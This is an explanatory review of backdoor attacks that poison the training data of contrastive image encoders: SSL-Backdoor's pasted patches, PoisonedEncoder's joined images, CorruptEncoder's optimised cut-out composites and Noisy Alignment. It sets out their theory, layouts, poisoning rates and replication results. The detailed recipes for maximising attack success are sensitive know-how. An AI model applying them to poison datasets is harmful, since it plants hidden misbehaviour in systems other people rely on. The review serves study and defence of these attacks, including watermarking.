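# Patch-trigger poisoning of contrastive image pretraining

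## The first view: a pasted patch is learned as a constant feature of its category

An encoder is a network that turns an image into a list of numbers, called a feature vector, for later classifiers to use. Encoders can learn from unlabelled images, often too many for anyone to inspect by hand, so an attacker may be able to slip in a few hundred that carry a small visible patch. If the attack works, the encoder treats the patch as a sign of one category, and classifiers built on the encoder assign patched pictures to that category. Researchers call such a hidden response to a trigger a backdoor.

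They have explained the link between patch and category in three ways. On the first view, the encoder learns the patch as a constant feature of the category. On the second, it learns the link when one random crop of a poisoned image shows the object and another shows the patch. The third view adds that the encoder must also learn to ignore the rest of the patched image.

An attacker who wants an encoder to link a patch with Rottweilers can paste the patch on pictures of Rottweilers and hope that the encoder learns the link during training. Saha, Tejankar and colleagues tried this attack, called SSL-Backdoor, on encoders that learn from unlabeled images (*Backdoor Attacks on Self-Supervised Learning*, CVPR 2022).

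The attacker chooses a target category, such as Rottweilers, and a small coloured square, the trigger patch. The attacker pastes the square at a random spot on several hundred pictures of that category and leaves them where someone collecting training data will find them. The victim then pretrains an encoder on the collected images. Someone trains a linear probe, a simple classifier, on top of the frozen encoder using clean labelled images. If the attack works, the probe behaves normally on ordinary photographs but classifies a picture of a laptop with the square on it as a Rottweiler. The attacker does not alter any labels, the training code or the probe.

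### Why the patch might stick to the category

Contrastive pretraining makes two views of every training image, each one a random crop with altered colours, and rewards the encoder for giving the two views similar features. For an image $i$, MoCo v2, one of the standard methods, minimises

$$\ell_i = -\log \frac{\exp(\mathrm{sim}(z_i, z_i')/\tau)}{\exp(\mathrm{sim}(z_i, z_i')/\tau) + \sum_k \exp(\mathrm{sim}(z_i, z_k)/\tau)}$$

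Here $z_i$ and $z_i'$ are the features of the two views, the $z_k$ are features of other images, sim measures how similar two vectors are, and $\tau$ is a constant that sets how strongly differences in similarity affect the loss. The loss falls when the two views resemble each other more than they resemble other images. Training therefore favours any feature that survives cropping and recolouring and that few other images share.

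A trigger patch helps the encoder both match two views of the same image and tell that image apart from others. A dog may show its head in one view and a hind leg in the other, while the patch looks much the same wherever it appears. MoCo v2 compares each image with a queue of 65,536 stored features. If 0.5% of the training images carry the patch, only about 330 of those features come from patched images, so the patch distinguishes a poisoned image from all the rest. Saha and colleagues argue that the encoder becomes good at detecting the patch because its appearance is so rigid. They also argue that, because the patch occurs only with the target category, the encoder comes to treat it as part of that category's usual context, much as it might treat water as part of the context of a goose.

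Detection and association need separate evidence, because an encoder could detect the patch very well and still place patched laptops away from the Rottweilers. The probe was trained only on clean images, so the attack succeeds only if the patch moves a feature vector in a direction that the probe already classifies as "Rottweiler". The loss doesn't guarantee this. If half of the Rottweilers in the training set carry the patch, an encoder that detects it well might just as easily separate the patched Rottweilers from the clean ones.

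In an earlier draft under the same title, Saha and colleagues explained the attack differently. They argued that random cropping sometimes leaves the patch in one view and only the dog in the other, and that pulling those two views together teaches the encoder that the patch goes with dogs. They backed away from this explanation in the published paper, after a control run in which the patch appeared in only one view and the attack almost stopped working.

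### Ten categories on ImageNet-100

The main experiment used ImageNet-100, a 100-class subset of ImageNet, a standard collection of labelled photographs. The subset has about 127,000 training images, or roughly 1,300 per category. In each run, Saha and colleagues pasted a 50-by-50-pixel patch, about 5% of the image area, on half the images of one category. This poisoned 650 images, a poisoning rate of 0.5% of the training set. They then pretrained a ResNet-18 (a small convolutional network) for 200 epochs, or passes through the data, and trained the linear probe on 1% of the labels, around 13 images per category. They repeated this for ten categories, each with its own patch.

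The attack was scored by pasting the patch on the validation images, 50 from each category, and counting false positives (FP), the images from other categories that the probe assigned to the target category. The other categories have 4,950 images in total, so 495 FP would be an attack success rate (ASR) of 10%.

They compared MoCo v2, BYOL and MSF, three pretraining methods that pull views together. Unlike MoCo v2, BYOL does not compare an image with other images. One network learns to predict the features that a slowly updated copy of itself produces for the other view. MSF (mean shift) pulls a view toward the ten nearest neighbours of the other view in a memory of stored features. The results below are averages over the ten pairs of category and patch, with the ASR calculated from the FP.

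| Method | Labels for the probe | FP on patched images, clean encoder | FP on patched images, poisoned encoder | ASR | Accuracy on unpatched images, clean / poisoned encoder |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MoCo v2 | 1% | 23 | 461 | 9.3% | 49.9% / 50.1% |
| BYOL | 1% | 15 | 1,442 | 29.1% | 60.0% / 61.6% |
| MSF | 1% | 13 | 830 | 16.8% | 59.0% / 60.1% |
| MoCo v2 | 10% | 19 | 606 | 12.2% | 62.2% / 61.6% |
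| BYOL | 10% | 17 | 1,872 | 37.8% | 72.9% / 72.7% |
| MSF | 10% | 14 | 1,491 | 30.1% | 67.5% / 68.4% |

Poisoning multiplied the false positives by about 20 for MoCo v2 and by more than 90 for BYOL at 1% of the labels. Accuracy on ordinary images did not suffer, so a victim who tests the encoder in the usual way would not notice the poisoning. With MoCo v2, however, nine in ten patched images were still classified outside the target category.

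Results varied widely around these averages by category. For MoCo v2 at 1% of the labels, false positives (FP) ranged from 96 for pickup truck (1.9% ASR) to 1,480 for tabby cat (30%). Tabby cat accounted for almost a third of all false positives, and without it the average drops to about 348. For BYOL, the count ranged from 289 for vacuum cleaner to 3,682 for gas mask, which is 74% of the possible total.

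Which categories were easy targets depended on the method. Ambulance gave 103 FP with MoCo v2, 916 with BYOL and 2,520 with MSF, while tabby cat gave 1,480, 1,869 and 35, respectively. Each category had only one patch, so these runs cannot separate the effect of the category from the effect of the patch.

The strongest evidence for the paper's account is probably a failed attack. With MSF and Rottweiler as the target, the poisoned encoder produced 14 false positives, no more than a clean encoder. Yet accuracy on patched images fell from 53.9% with the clean encoder to 38.8% with the poisoned one. The encoder clearly reacted to the patch, but the patched images moved to categories other than Rottweiler. Tabby cat shows the same pattern under MSF. These runs suggest that the encoder detected the patch without associating it much with the target category. The images may have gone to related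 categories, since in a separate run on the full ImageNet many patched images were classified as other breeds of dog.

More clean labels for the probe made the attack stronger on average, although a victim might hope they would weaken it. BYOL with gas mask as the target reached 4,274 FP at 10% of the labels, and the probe's overall accuracy on patched images fell to 11%. MSF with goose went from 607 to 3,379, and even MSF with Rottweiler rose from 14 to 382. MoCo v2 with ambulance was an exception, falling from 103 to 72. A plausible reason for the general rise is that the probe can locate a category only roughly in feature space from 13 images. With about 130, it locates the target category more accurately, and with it the direction in which the patch shifts an image's features.

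### How well the result holds up

Tejankar, Sanjabi and colleagues (2023), in *Defending Against Patch-based Backdoor Attacks on Self-Supervised Learning*, reran the ten pairs at the same poisoning rate and with 1% of the labels. Two of these researchers had also worked on the original paper. The counts were higher this time, at 703 FP (14.2% ASR) for MoCo v2 and 2,080 FP (42.0% ASR) for BYOL. The new BYOL encoders were also more accurate on clean images than the original ones, which may explain part of the rise, but the new MoCo v2 encoders were not.

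Some of the difference is probably training noise. Tejankar and colleagues tested BYOL encoders at intervals during pretraining, and the count for Rottweiler fell from 3,145 at epoch 60 to 1,787 at epoch 80, rose to 2,689 at epoch 100, and ended at 1,927. Saha and colleagues had reported 966 for the same pair. A twofold difference between two single runs is therefore weak evidence of a real effect, and the category-by-category figures above deserve the same caution.

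In the same checkpoints, after 20 of the 200 epochs, the BYOL encoders had a clean accuracy of 27%, and patching the validation images produced only 73 false positives for Rottweiler and 68 for ambulance. By epoch 60, accuracy had risen to 53% and the counts to 3,145 and 285. Ambulance did not pass 1,000 until epoch 100. This fits the idea that the patch becomes associated with a category, because the encoder has to separate that category from others before it can associate anything with it, but it does not show what causes the association.

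Tejankar and colleagues also tested a patch that was a strictly constant feature of its category. They pasted it on all 700 training pictures of one dish from Food-101, a dataset of food photographs, and added these pictures to ImageNet-100. The training data for a BYOL encoder then showed the dish almost exclusively with the patch. On Food-101 test images, the average over four dishes was 3,127 false positives out of a possible 5,000, against 28 for a clean encoder. The lowest count among the four was 2,158, for panna cotta.

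An independent test was much less favourable. Dai, Gao and colleagues (2026), in *Repurposing and Evaluating the (In)Feasibility of Dataset Poisoning enabled Watermarking*, compared six poisoning attacks under the same training conditions. They poisoned 1% of the training set of CIFAR-10, a dataset of tiny images in ten categories, with truck as the target. SSL-Backdoor reached an ASR of about 13% with MoCo v2 and 39% with BYOL, compared with about 10% for random guessing. Tejankar and colleagues had reported 62% for BYOL on CIFAR-10 at half that poisoning rate, with airplane as the target.

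On ImageNet-100, Dai and colleagues found that SSL-Backdoor stayed near the random baseline with all four methods they tried, including MoCo v2 and BYOL. They attributed this to the attack's sensitivity to the dataset and its resolution, but that cannot be the whole explanation, because the favourable results also come from ImageNet-100. The choice of target, the patch or some detail of training presumably matters more than either group's averages show. The ASRs of 9% to 42% are best read as averages over ten particular pairs in one group's training set-up, and a new pair in a different set-up could easily have an ASR near zero.

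### Methods that do not compare views

If the attack depends on pulling two views together, pretraining methods that never do so should resist it, and Saha and colleagues tested three. Jigsaw trains a network to work out the order of shuffled image tiles, and RotNet trains one to work out how far an image has been turned. After poisoning they averaged 58 and 63 FP, against 47 and 49 for their clean versions. But these encoders hardly separate the categories, and with 1% of the labels their probes reached only 19% to 20% accuracy. BYOL after 20 epochs, at 27%, gave only slightly higher counts, so weak features could explain the result. With 10% of the labels Jigsaw and RotNet reached 36% and 40%, and poisoning still did not raise their FP, which slightly supports the idea that the attack depends on pulling views together. The third method, the masked autoencoder (MAE), learns by filling in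 hidden parts of an image. It is a better test because its features are good, and its FP rose only from 13 to 82. But MAE did badly under a linear probe, so Saha and colleagues fine-tuned the whole network on the labeled images instead, which they concede may have weakened the attack. Tejankar and colleagues point out that the architecture also differed, since MAE used a vision transformer and the other methods a ResNet-18. They poisoned MoCo v3, a contrastive method, on the same kind of transformer, and fine-tuning cut its FP from 1,709 to 686. Fine-tuned MAE gave 98, though that figure covers four categories and the MoCo v3 figure covers ten. Fine-tuning therefore explains much of MAE's apparent resistance, but the remaining sevenfold gap is better evidence that the attack depends on pulling views together than anything from Jigsaw or RotNet.

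### Patches on every category

If an encoder associates a patch with a category because the patch appears only in that category, then spreading the patch over all categories should prevent the association. Saha and colleagues tested this untargeted variant with MoCo v2. They pasted a patch on a random 5% of the training images (about 6,500) and repeated the experiment with five different patches. Accuracy on patched validation images averaged 46.6% with a clean encoder and 41.7% with the poisoned ones.

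Saha and colleagues call this drop much lower than the one in the targeted attack, despite the larger number of poisoned images, and reason that the encoder cannot tie the patch strongly to any category when it appears on all of them. That remark dates from the earlier draft, in which they had poisoned every image of the target category and accuracy on patched images had fallen by 13 points. In the main runs of the published paper, with half the category poisoned, MoCo v2 lost only 4.5 points (from 47.0% to 42.5%), so the two drops are about the same size. The comparison therefore supports only a weaker claim, that the untargeted attack needed ten times as many poisoned images to do the same damage. That is still what one would expect if exclusivity matters. But the experiment measured overall accuracy and not which categories the patched images were assigned to, so it is only indirect evidence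 about association.

The effect varied by patch, from a 16-point drop in the encoder's accuracy to no drop. The patch that had no effect had been paired with ambulance in the targeted runs, where MoCo v2 had also barely responded to it. The most damaging patch had been paired with Rottweiler, where accuracy on patched images had dropped by 11 points. With only five patches this is suggestive at most, but MoCo v2 seems to have failed to learn the ambulance patch itself, and the category may have had little to do with it. BYOL and MSF had no difficulty with the same patch.

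### Where patched images land in feature space

The counts so far all depend on a probe. To look at the encoder directly, Saha and colleagues plotted the features of 500 clean validation images from ten categories, including the target category, and 50 random patched images. They used t-SNE, which maps long feature vectors onto a plane and tries to keep neighbours together. The patched images were scattered among all the categories when the encoder was clean, but gathered close to the target category's clean images when it was poisoned.

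This places the effect in the encoder rather than the probe. It also fits both parts of the paper's explanation: the patched images gather together although they depict different things, as expected if the encoder detects the patch strongly, and they gather next to the target. However, the published plots show favourable cases. They cover MoCo v2 with tabby cat and BYOL with gas mask, the pairs with the most false positives for each method at 1% of the labels, and MSF with laptop, which was also well above that method's average. A plot of MSF with Rottweiler would have been a harder test. Distances between groups on a t-SNE plot also don't reliably reflect distances in the original space, so the plots are weaker evidence that the patched images are close to the target than that they are close to one another.

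Dai and colleagues independently found that patched images cluster in feature space whatever they depict, even under attacks with low success rates. They were able to use this clustering to turn four attacks, including SSL-Backdoor, into watermarks. A dataset's owner would plant the patch in the data, then later query a suspect encoder with patched images and check whether their features lie unusually close together. This test uses only the encoder's features and does not require the patched images to land in the target category.

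## The second view: one crop must show the object and the other the patch

Saha and colleagues had dropped the explanation that a crop of the patch is paired with a crop of the dog during training, but another group of researchers based two attacks on it. Their poisoned pictures place the patch and the object apart, so that a crop can show either one alone.

### Joining two images

The earlier of these attacks, *PoisonedEncoder* (Liu, Jia and Gong, 2022), aims to make a classifier mislabel one particular clean photograph, and it did not originally use a patch. For example, an attacker might want a traffic-sign classifier to label a particular photograph of a stop sign as a speed limit. The attacker has some reference images, which are pictures of the target category, and, as in SSL-Backdoor, can only add images to the pretraining set.

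Liu and colleagues wrote the attacker's goal as one optimisation problem nested inside another:

$$\max_{X_p}\ \frac{1}{|R|}\sum_{x_r \in R} \mathrm{sim}\big(f_{\theta^*}(x_t),\, f_{\theta^*}(x_r)\big) \quad\text{where}\quad \theta^* = \arg\min_\theta \mathcal{L}(X_c \cup X_p;\, \theta)$$

Here $x_t$ is the chosen photograph, $R$ is the set of reference images, $X_c$ and $X_p$ are the clean and poisoned training images, $f_\theta$ is the encoder with parameters $\theta$, and $\mathcal{L}$ is the contrastive loss. The attacker looks for poisoned images such that, after the victim trains on them, the encoder gives the chosen photograph features close to those of the reference images. Solving this directly would require working out how each pixel of a poisoned image changes the outcome of a whole training run, but the attacker knows neither the rest of the training data nor the victim's loss.

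Liu and colleagues made a poisoned image by joining the chosen photograph to a reference image, side by side or one above the other. When one crop falls on the chosen photograph and the other on the reference image, training pulls their features together, as the attacker wants.

In the main experiments, they added 500 joined images (1%) to CIFAR-10 and pretrained with SimCLR, a contrastive method that compares each view with the other images in the same batch. They then trained a classifier for STL-10, a dataset of ten kinds of animals and vehicles. They ran ten trials, each with a different chosen photograph, and the classifier assigned the photograph to the target category in eight of them.

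A comparison with blended images gives some support to the view that crops matter. Liu and colleagues adapted an older attack that mixes the chosen photograph and a reference image pixel by pixel, so that every crop contains some of both. With the same photographs and reference images, blending succeeded in five of ten trials. The average similarity between the features of the chosen photograph and those of the reference images was 0.18 without an attack, 0.46 with blended images and 0.69 with joined ones. Keeping the two images in separate areas therefore helped, but blending also had a clear effect.

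Liu and colleagues adapted the design to patches. They pasted a patch on pictures from other categories and joined each patched picture to a reference image. With 50 reference images of airplanes and the same 1% poisoning rate, the STL-10 classifier assigned 96.5% of patched test images to "airplane", averaged over ten trials. That is a much higher ASR than pasting gave on ImageNet-100, but the conditions were easier. The images were only 32 by 32 pixels, the patch covered almost a tenth of each, and airplane was the only target category they tried.

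### Cut-out objects on unrelated backgrounds

The same three researchers, now with Jinghuai Zhang as lead author, turned this design into a patch-trigger attack called CorruptEncoder. They described it in *Data Poisoning based Backdoor Attacks to Contrastive Learning* (Zhang, Liu and colleagues, 2022), a preprint that appeared at CVPR in 2024.

SSL-Backdoor pastes the patch on whole pictures of the target category, so both views of a poisoned picture come from the same target image. Critics argue that the encoder therefore fails to build a strong link between the patch and the category. The attacker also has to collect hundreds of suitable pictures.

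This criticism is incomplete, because random crops of a pasted picture can also leave the patch in one view and out of the other. The difference is presumably that the crop with the patch usually also shows part of the dog in a pasted picture, so the encoder can match dog with dog and ignore the patch. If the patch lies on an unrelated scene, it is the only thing in that crop that recurs from one poisoned picture to the next. This might also explain why Saha and colleagues' attack almost stopped working when the patch appeared in only one view, because both views could still show the dog.

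Zhang and colleagues also saw a weakness in PoisonedEncoder. An attacker with only a few reference images has to reuse each one hundreds of times, always with the same background. The encoder may then associate the patch with a particular lawn or sofa instead of with the dog.

CorruptEncoder therefore uses reference objects, which Zhang and colleagues cut out of the reference images by hand. For each composite poison, the attacker picks a reference object and an unrelated background picture at random, resizes or crops the background, and places the object and the patch on it without overlap. The attacker also chooses at random whether the object goes to the left of, to the right of, above or below the patch.

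### The chance that two crops separate object and patch

The main theoretical contribution is a calculation of how often two random crops of a composite show the object and the patch separately. Let $o$ be the rectangle that the object occupies, $e$ the patch, and $V_1$ and $V_2$ two square crops with side $s$. Zhang and colleagues define

$$p_1(s) = \Pr\{V_1 \subset o \ \text{and}\ V_1 \cap e = \emptyset\}$$

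$$p_2(s) = \Pr\{V_2 \supset e \ \text{and}\ V_2 \cap o = \emptyset\}$$

So $p_1$ is the chance that a crop lies entirely inside the object, and $p_2$ is the chance that a crop contains the whole patch and none of the object. The conditions differ because the object is much larger than the patch. A crop of part of a dog still has the features of a dog, whereas Zhang and colleagues want the entire patch in view so that the encoder can recognise its pattern. The two crops are independent, so the chance that both conditions hold is $p_1(s)\,p_2(s)$. Averaging over crop sizes up to $S$, the shorter side of the composite, gives

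$$p = \frac{1}{S}\int_0^S p_1(s)\,p_2(s)\,ds$$

In one example, a 100 by 100 pixel object sits at the left end of a 200 by 100 background, with a 20-pixel patch in the centre of the right half. Crops are 60 by 60, and a crop's left edge is equally likely to fall anywhere from 0 to 140. If it falls between 0 and 40, the crop lies inside the object. If it falls between 100 and 140, the crop misses the object and contains the whole patch. Anywhere in between, the crop includes part of the object and part of the background. The crop's vertical position doesn't matter, because a 60-pixel crop in a picture 100 pixels high always covers the patch's rows. A crop therefore has a 40/140, or 2/7, chance of lying inside the object and the same chance of containing the whole patch without the object. The chance that the first view is the object crop and the second is the patch crop is 4/49, about 8%.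 The reverse order is equally likely, so about 16% of pairs show the object in one view and the patch in the other.

Other crop sizes give a lower $p$. A crop smaller than 20 pixels cannot contain the patch, and one close to 100 pixels has almost no room to move within either half. Averaged over all sizes, $p$ in this example is about 2.2%, or 4.5% if both orders count. Over 200 epochs, each poisoned image would then supply about nine pairs of the kind the attack is meant to exploit and about 190 others.

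### Where to put the object and the patch

Zhang and colleagues prove two theorems about the layout that makes $p$ largest. The first is that, with the object on the left and the patch on the right, the object should touch the left edge of the background and the patch should sit in the centre of the remaining area.

Moving the object does not affect $p_1$, because the number of crop positions inside it stays the same. But moving it away from the edge takes space from the patch's side and leaves a useless strip on the other side, so $p_2$ falls or stays the same. The patch belongs in the centre because a crop has to surround it without touching the object or leaving the picture. If the patch is close to one border, fewer crops can contain it. Zhang and colleagues state the theorem with the object in a corner, but their proof shows that any position along the edge gives the same $p$.

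According to the second theorem, the background in a side-by-side layout should be no taller than the object. Extra height gives both crops more possible positions, none of which lie inside the object. It can give the patch's crop a little more room, but never enough to compensate. In the example, doubling the height to 200 pixels and keeping the patch in the middle of its half cuts both probabilities from 2/7 to 4/49, and their product from 8% to 0.7%. The same results hold for layouts with the object above or below the patch, with height and width exchanged.

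Zhang and colleagues found no formula for the best width of a side-by-side background. They calculated $p$ numerically for objects of several sizes and found that it peaks when the background is about twice as wide as the object. A narrower background leaves too little room for a crop that contains the patch but avoids the object. In the example, 60-pixel crops cannot separate the two if the background is 150 pixels wide. With a wider background, more crops show neither the object nor the whole patch. Widening it to 300 pixels lowers the chance for 60-pixel crops from 8% to under 3%.

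### How real crops differ

The calculation assumes square crops whose side length is uniformly distributed, but pretraining code usually uses the function RandomResizedCrop. This function draws a share of the image's area from a uniform distribution, draws an aspect ratio, and places the rectangle anywhere in the image, according to *Grounding inductive biases in natural images* (2021). *When Does Contrastive Visual Representation Learning Work?* (2021) reports that SimCLR's crops cover between 8% and 100% of the image, with aspect ratios from 3/4 to 4/3. Liu and colleagues used the same range of areas in their experiments, which included SimCLR and MoCo. *Reverse Engineering Self-Supervised Learning* (2023) describes SimCLR's procedure as common among similar methods.

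A uniform distribution of areas gives more large crops than a uniform distribution of side lengths. In the example, the 8% minimum also rules out square crops smaller than 40 pixels. The theorem about placement should still hold, because its proof shows that the recommended placement is at least as good as any other for every crop size, regardless of how often each size occurs. Rectangular crops should not change the result either, because horizontal and vertical positions enter the calculation as separate factors.

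The advice on background size is less well supported. The proof about height compares backgrounds at a fixed crop size, but RandomResizedCrop sets each crop's area as a random share of the image's area, so a larger background also produces larger crops. The factor of about two is also a compromise that depends on the mix of crop sizes. In the example, the best width is 160 pixels for 40-pixel crops, 200 for 60-pixel crops and 240 for 80-pixel crops.

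The theory also treats the object as a solid rectangle. With a cut-out dog, the background shows around the legs and head, so some crops that count as "inside the object" would show very little of the dog.

### Attack success with three reference objects

Zhang and colleagues pretrained a ResNet-18 with MoCo v2 for 200 epochs on ImageNet100-A, a set of 100 ImageNet categories they chose at random. They added 650 composites (0.5%), built from only three reference objects, with backgrounds from Places365, a dataset of scene photographs. The patch was a 40-by-40 square of random colours. They placed it at a random point near the centre of the free area, rather than exactly at the centre, to make it harder to detect.

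They then trained linear probes for four tasks, each with its own target category. ImageNet100-B has another 100 ImageNet categories, Pets has cat and dog breeds, and Flowers has 102 kinds of flower. The attack's ASRs are averages over three trials.

| Task | Target category | ASR, clean encoder | ASR, poisoned encoder | Accuracy on unpatched images, clean / poisoned encoder |
|---|---|---|---|---|
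| ImageNet100-A | Greater Swiss Mountain dog | 0.4% | 96.2% | 69.3% / 69.6% |
| ImageNet100-B | African hunting dog | 0.4% | 89.9% | 60.8% / 61.2% |
| Pets | Havanese | 1.5% | 72.1% | 55.8% / 56.9% |
| Flowers | lotus | 0% | 89.0% | 70.8% / 69.7% |

In the same experiments, pasting the patch on 650 target images gave an ASR of 5.5% on ImageNet100-A. CorruptEncoder's ASR also varied less between target categories than the pasting attack's had in Saha and colleagues' runs. On ImageNet100-B, three more targets had ASRs of 84.3% (ski mask), 90.6% (Rottweiler) and 99.4% (komondor, a breed of sheepdog). As with pasting, the poisoning did not noticeably reduce accuracy on ordinary images.

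The pretraining set has no African hunting dog category, so the encoder saw practically nothing of these dogs except three cut-outs, repeated in 650 composites. Yet in the ImageNet100-B result, the probe assigned nine in ten patched images to that category, which is somewhat surprising if one thinks of the patch as a constant feature of its category. The encoder must have learned features from other animals that placed the three cut-outs near real African hunting dogs, so the composites only had to bring the patch close to the cut-outs.

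Zhang and colleagues report high ASRs with the pretraining methods SimCLR, MSF and SwAV as well as MoCo v2. SwAV matches the clusters to which views belong. *Unsupervised Learning of Visual Features by Contrasting Cluster Assignments* (2020), which introduced the method, uses two crops that cover 14% to 100% of the image and several small ones that cover 5% to 14%. The small crops fit easily within either half of a composite like the one in the example, so SwAV should offer more chances to separate object and patch than a method with two large crops.

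Zhang and colleagues also changed the pretraining data but kept African hunting dog as the target. With MSCOCO, a dataset of everyday scenes that usually contain several objects, the ASR was 93.4% for MoCo v2 and 93.5% for MSF. With SUN397, a dataset of places, it was 93.2% and 99.8%.

### Does the best width confirm the theory?

CorruptEncoder also differs from pasting in its backgrounds and repeated cut-outs, so its high ASRs could have causes other than separating object and patch. Changing only the layout is a more specific test. Zhang and colleagues pretrained encoders on composites with backgrounds of different widths, and the ASR peaked when the background was twice as wide as the object, as their calculation had predicted.

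However, the rival account predicts much the same peak. If the encoder learns the patch mainly from pairs in which both views show it, as Saha and colleagues came to believe, then learning depends on the chance that both crops contain the whole patch. The table gives the probabilities for both accounts in the earlier example, under the same assumptions about crops and with the patch always in the centre of the free area.

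| Background width (object is 100 pixels wide) | One crop inside the object, the other with the patch and no object | Both crops contain the whole patch |
|---|---|---|
| 150 pixels | 0.5% | 2.2% |
| 200 pixels | 4.5% | 5.0% |
| 300 pixels | 2.4% | 3.4% |

Under both accounts, 200 pixels should be the best of these three widths. On a narrow background, the patch is close to the edge of the picture, where random crops cover it less often. On a wide one, crops of a given size are more likely to miss it. The measured peak therefore supports using the layout, but is little evidence of why it works. The two accounts differ more in how steeply the ASR should fall on narrow backgrounds. At 150 pixels, separated pairs are about a ninth as common as at 200, while pairs with the patch in both views are still almost half as common. Even this difference would be hard to detect from ASRs, which need not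 rise in proportion to the number of useful pairs.

### CorruptEncoder+ and the dependence on the reference objects

The attack can also fail after the composites have brought the patch close to the reference objects, because the patched images end up in the target category only if the probe assigns the reference objects to that category. Zhang and colleagues acknowledge this limit. They write that with only three reference objects, the attack may fail if those objects mainly have features that several categories share.

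Training on the composites can make this worse. It moves the features of the patch toward those of the object, but also the features of the object toward those of the patch, and so possibly away from the rest of the category. Zhang and colleagues designed an extended attack, CorruptEncoder+, to counter this. Its goal has two terms:

$$\max_{X_p}\ \big[\,\mathrm{sim}(f_o, f_e) + \lambda\,\mathrm{sim}(f_o, f_{cls})\,\big]$$

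Here $f_o$, $f_e$ and $f_{cls}$ are the features of the reference object, the patch and the centre of the target category. The attacker uses the ordinary composites for the first term. For the second, the attacker collects a few more pictures of the category, called support images, and joins each to a reference image, much as in PoisonedEncoder. Random crops then pair the reference image with other images of its category, which keeps its features near the centre. The attacker does not control training, so the only way to set the weight $\lambda$ is to make joined pairs a share $\lambda/(1+\lambda)$ of the poisoned images.

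The gain was largest on Pets, where the basic attack had been weakest. With five support images, and with joined pairs making up 130 of the 650 poisoned images, the ASR rose from 72.1% to 93.6%. It was 79.7% with one support image and 97.9% with ten. The total number of poisoned images was the same throughout, so the improvement came from using them differently. Raising the number of joined pairs to 260 made little difference (94.3%), and at 390 the ASR fell to 88.4%, presumably because too few composites were left for the model to learn to associate the patch with the object.

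These results fit the idea that the reference objects were the weak point on Pets. Pets also had the lowest clean accuracy of the tasks, and a probe that often confuses breeds may well misclassify three cut-out Havanese. Liu and colleagues saw a similar pattern with PoisonedEncoder. On STL-10, their attack succeeded every time for most target categories, but only 11% of the time for "dog" and 56% for "monkey", and the classifier was much less accurate on these two categories than on the rest.

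The reference and support images came from the test sets of the tasks under attack, so they are typical of the probe's inputs. An attacker who takes images from the web may need more of them to do as well.

### A less favourable re-run

Chen, Gui and colleagues (2025), in *Backdooring Self-Supervised Contrastive Learning by Noisy Alignment*, re-ran CorruptEncoder+ on ImageNet-100 with the reference images that Zhang and colleagues released. They used about 650 poisoned images, as in the original experiments, but got much lower ASRs: 55.1% with MoCo v2, 42.1% with SimCLR, 26.1% with SimSiam (a method similar to BYOL) and 20.4% with BYOL. In their tests, simple pasting did almost as well as CorruptEncoder+ with MoCo v2 and far better with BYOL.

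Zhang and colleagues had not tested BYOL or SimSiam, so those results do not contradict theirs. The MoCo v2 and SimCLR results are harder to reconcile with the original ones. Chen and colleagues proposed a competing attack, so they had less reason to tune this one. They also used different patches and trained for 300 epochs.

CorruptEncoder's ASR seems to depend on the length of training. Chen and colleagues tracked it through three pretraining runs, covering both MoCo v2 and BYOL. It reached 60% to 80% within the first 50 to 100 epochs and then often declined. They suggest that spreading different images apart late in training weakens the association between the patch and the reference image. The crop calculation cannot explain this decline, because crops separate the object from the patch just as often in the last epoch as in the first.

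## The third view: the rest of the triggered image must be suppressed as well

Chen and colleagues ran those comparisons to test their own attack, Noisy Alignment, which they published in August 2025. Even if an encoder has linked the patch with dogs, a patched panda's face and fur can outweigh the patch at test time. In their illustration, a classifier gives such a picture a 54% chance of being a panda and a 32% chance of being a dog. Strengthening the link between patch and category, which they call alignment, raises the probability of dog. They argue that the encoder must also learn to ignore the panda, which they call noise compression, and that earlier poisoning attacks neglect this.

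Their results give the premise some support. When they re-ran SSL-Backdoor with MoCo v2, 51% of patched test images were classified as the target category and 30% were still classified correctly. So in about 60% of the cases where the attack failed, the image's original content still determined the classification.

### What an attacker who controls training can do

The idea comes from attacks in which the attacker trains the encoder and then gives it to the victim. Chen and colleagues used BadEncoder, which Jia, Liu and Gong published in 2022, as their model. The attacker has reference images and a set of shadow images, which are unrelated pictures with the patch pasted on them. Training minimises the usual contrastive loss plus a second term:

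$$\mathcal{L}_{align} = \mathbb{E}\big[\,1 - \cos\big(f(x_s \oplus p),\, f(x_r)\big)\big]$$

Here $x_s$ is a shadow image, $p$ is the patch, $\oplus$ denotes pasting, $x_r$ is a randomly chosen reference image and $f$ is the encoder. The term is small when the features of patched images point in the same direction as those of the reference images, whatever the patched images show. On ImageNet-100, BadEncoder reached ASRs of 94% to 98% across four pretraining methods. Chen and colleagues treat such attacks as an upper bound on what poisoning can achieve.

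They then tried an attacker who keeps the contrastive loss but can insert pairs into the training batches, with one view from a patched shadow image and the other from a reference image. This variant, called oracle poisoning, did just as well (96% to 98.5%). The ordinary contrastive loss is enough when the model is trained on the right pairs, so the attack doesn't require changing the loss, which someone who only adds images cannot do. But the result doesn't isolate the effect of compression, because this attacker also supplies useful pairs far more reliably than random crops of fixed images could.

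"Upper bound" is also a loose description of BadEncoder. An attacker who controls training can do anything a poisoner can, but BadEncoder is only one way to use that control. On CIFAR-10, BadEncoder reached 65% to 82%, and Noisy Alignment beat it with three of the four methods.

### Splitting the feature vector

The formal argument takes the feature $u$ of a reference image, scaled to length 1, and the feature $v$ of a patched shadow image. It splits $v$ into a part along $u$ and a remainder at right angles to it:

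$$v = \alpha u + v_\perp, \qquad \alpha = v^\top u, \qquad \cos(v,u) = \frac{\alpha}{\sqrt{\alpha^2 + \|v_\perp\|^2}}$$

Suppose a patched panda has $\alpha = 0.6$ and a remainder of length 0.8, so that $v$ has length 1 and the cosine similarity is 0.6. If training raises the similarity to 0.96 and the length of $v$ stays at 1, the remainder has to shrink to 0.28. The part along $u$ goes from 0.75 times the length of the remainder to 3.4 times its length.

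Chen and colleagues find two objectives in this formula, raising $\alpha$ and shrinking $v_\perp$. Their derivatives are correct, and each change lowers the loss as long as $\alpha$ is positive. But the similarity depends only on the ratio of $\alpha$ to the length of $v_\perp$. Doubling $\alpha$ from 0.6 to 1.2 gives a similarity of 0.83, and so does halving the length of $v_\perp$ from 0.8 to 0.4, because both changes turn $v$ to the same direction and cosine similarity ignores length. So the algebra gives no reason to think that an attack could achieve alignment without compression. Any attack that pulls a crop with the patch toward a reference image, including CorruptEncoder, does both.

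A small remainder isn't strictly necessary either. If a remainder of 0.8 is spread evenly over 16 directions, each gets only 0.2, and dog wins with 0.6. Dog loses to panda, 0.6 to 0.8, if the whole remainder lies in the direction of the panda category.

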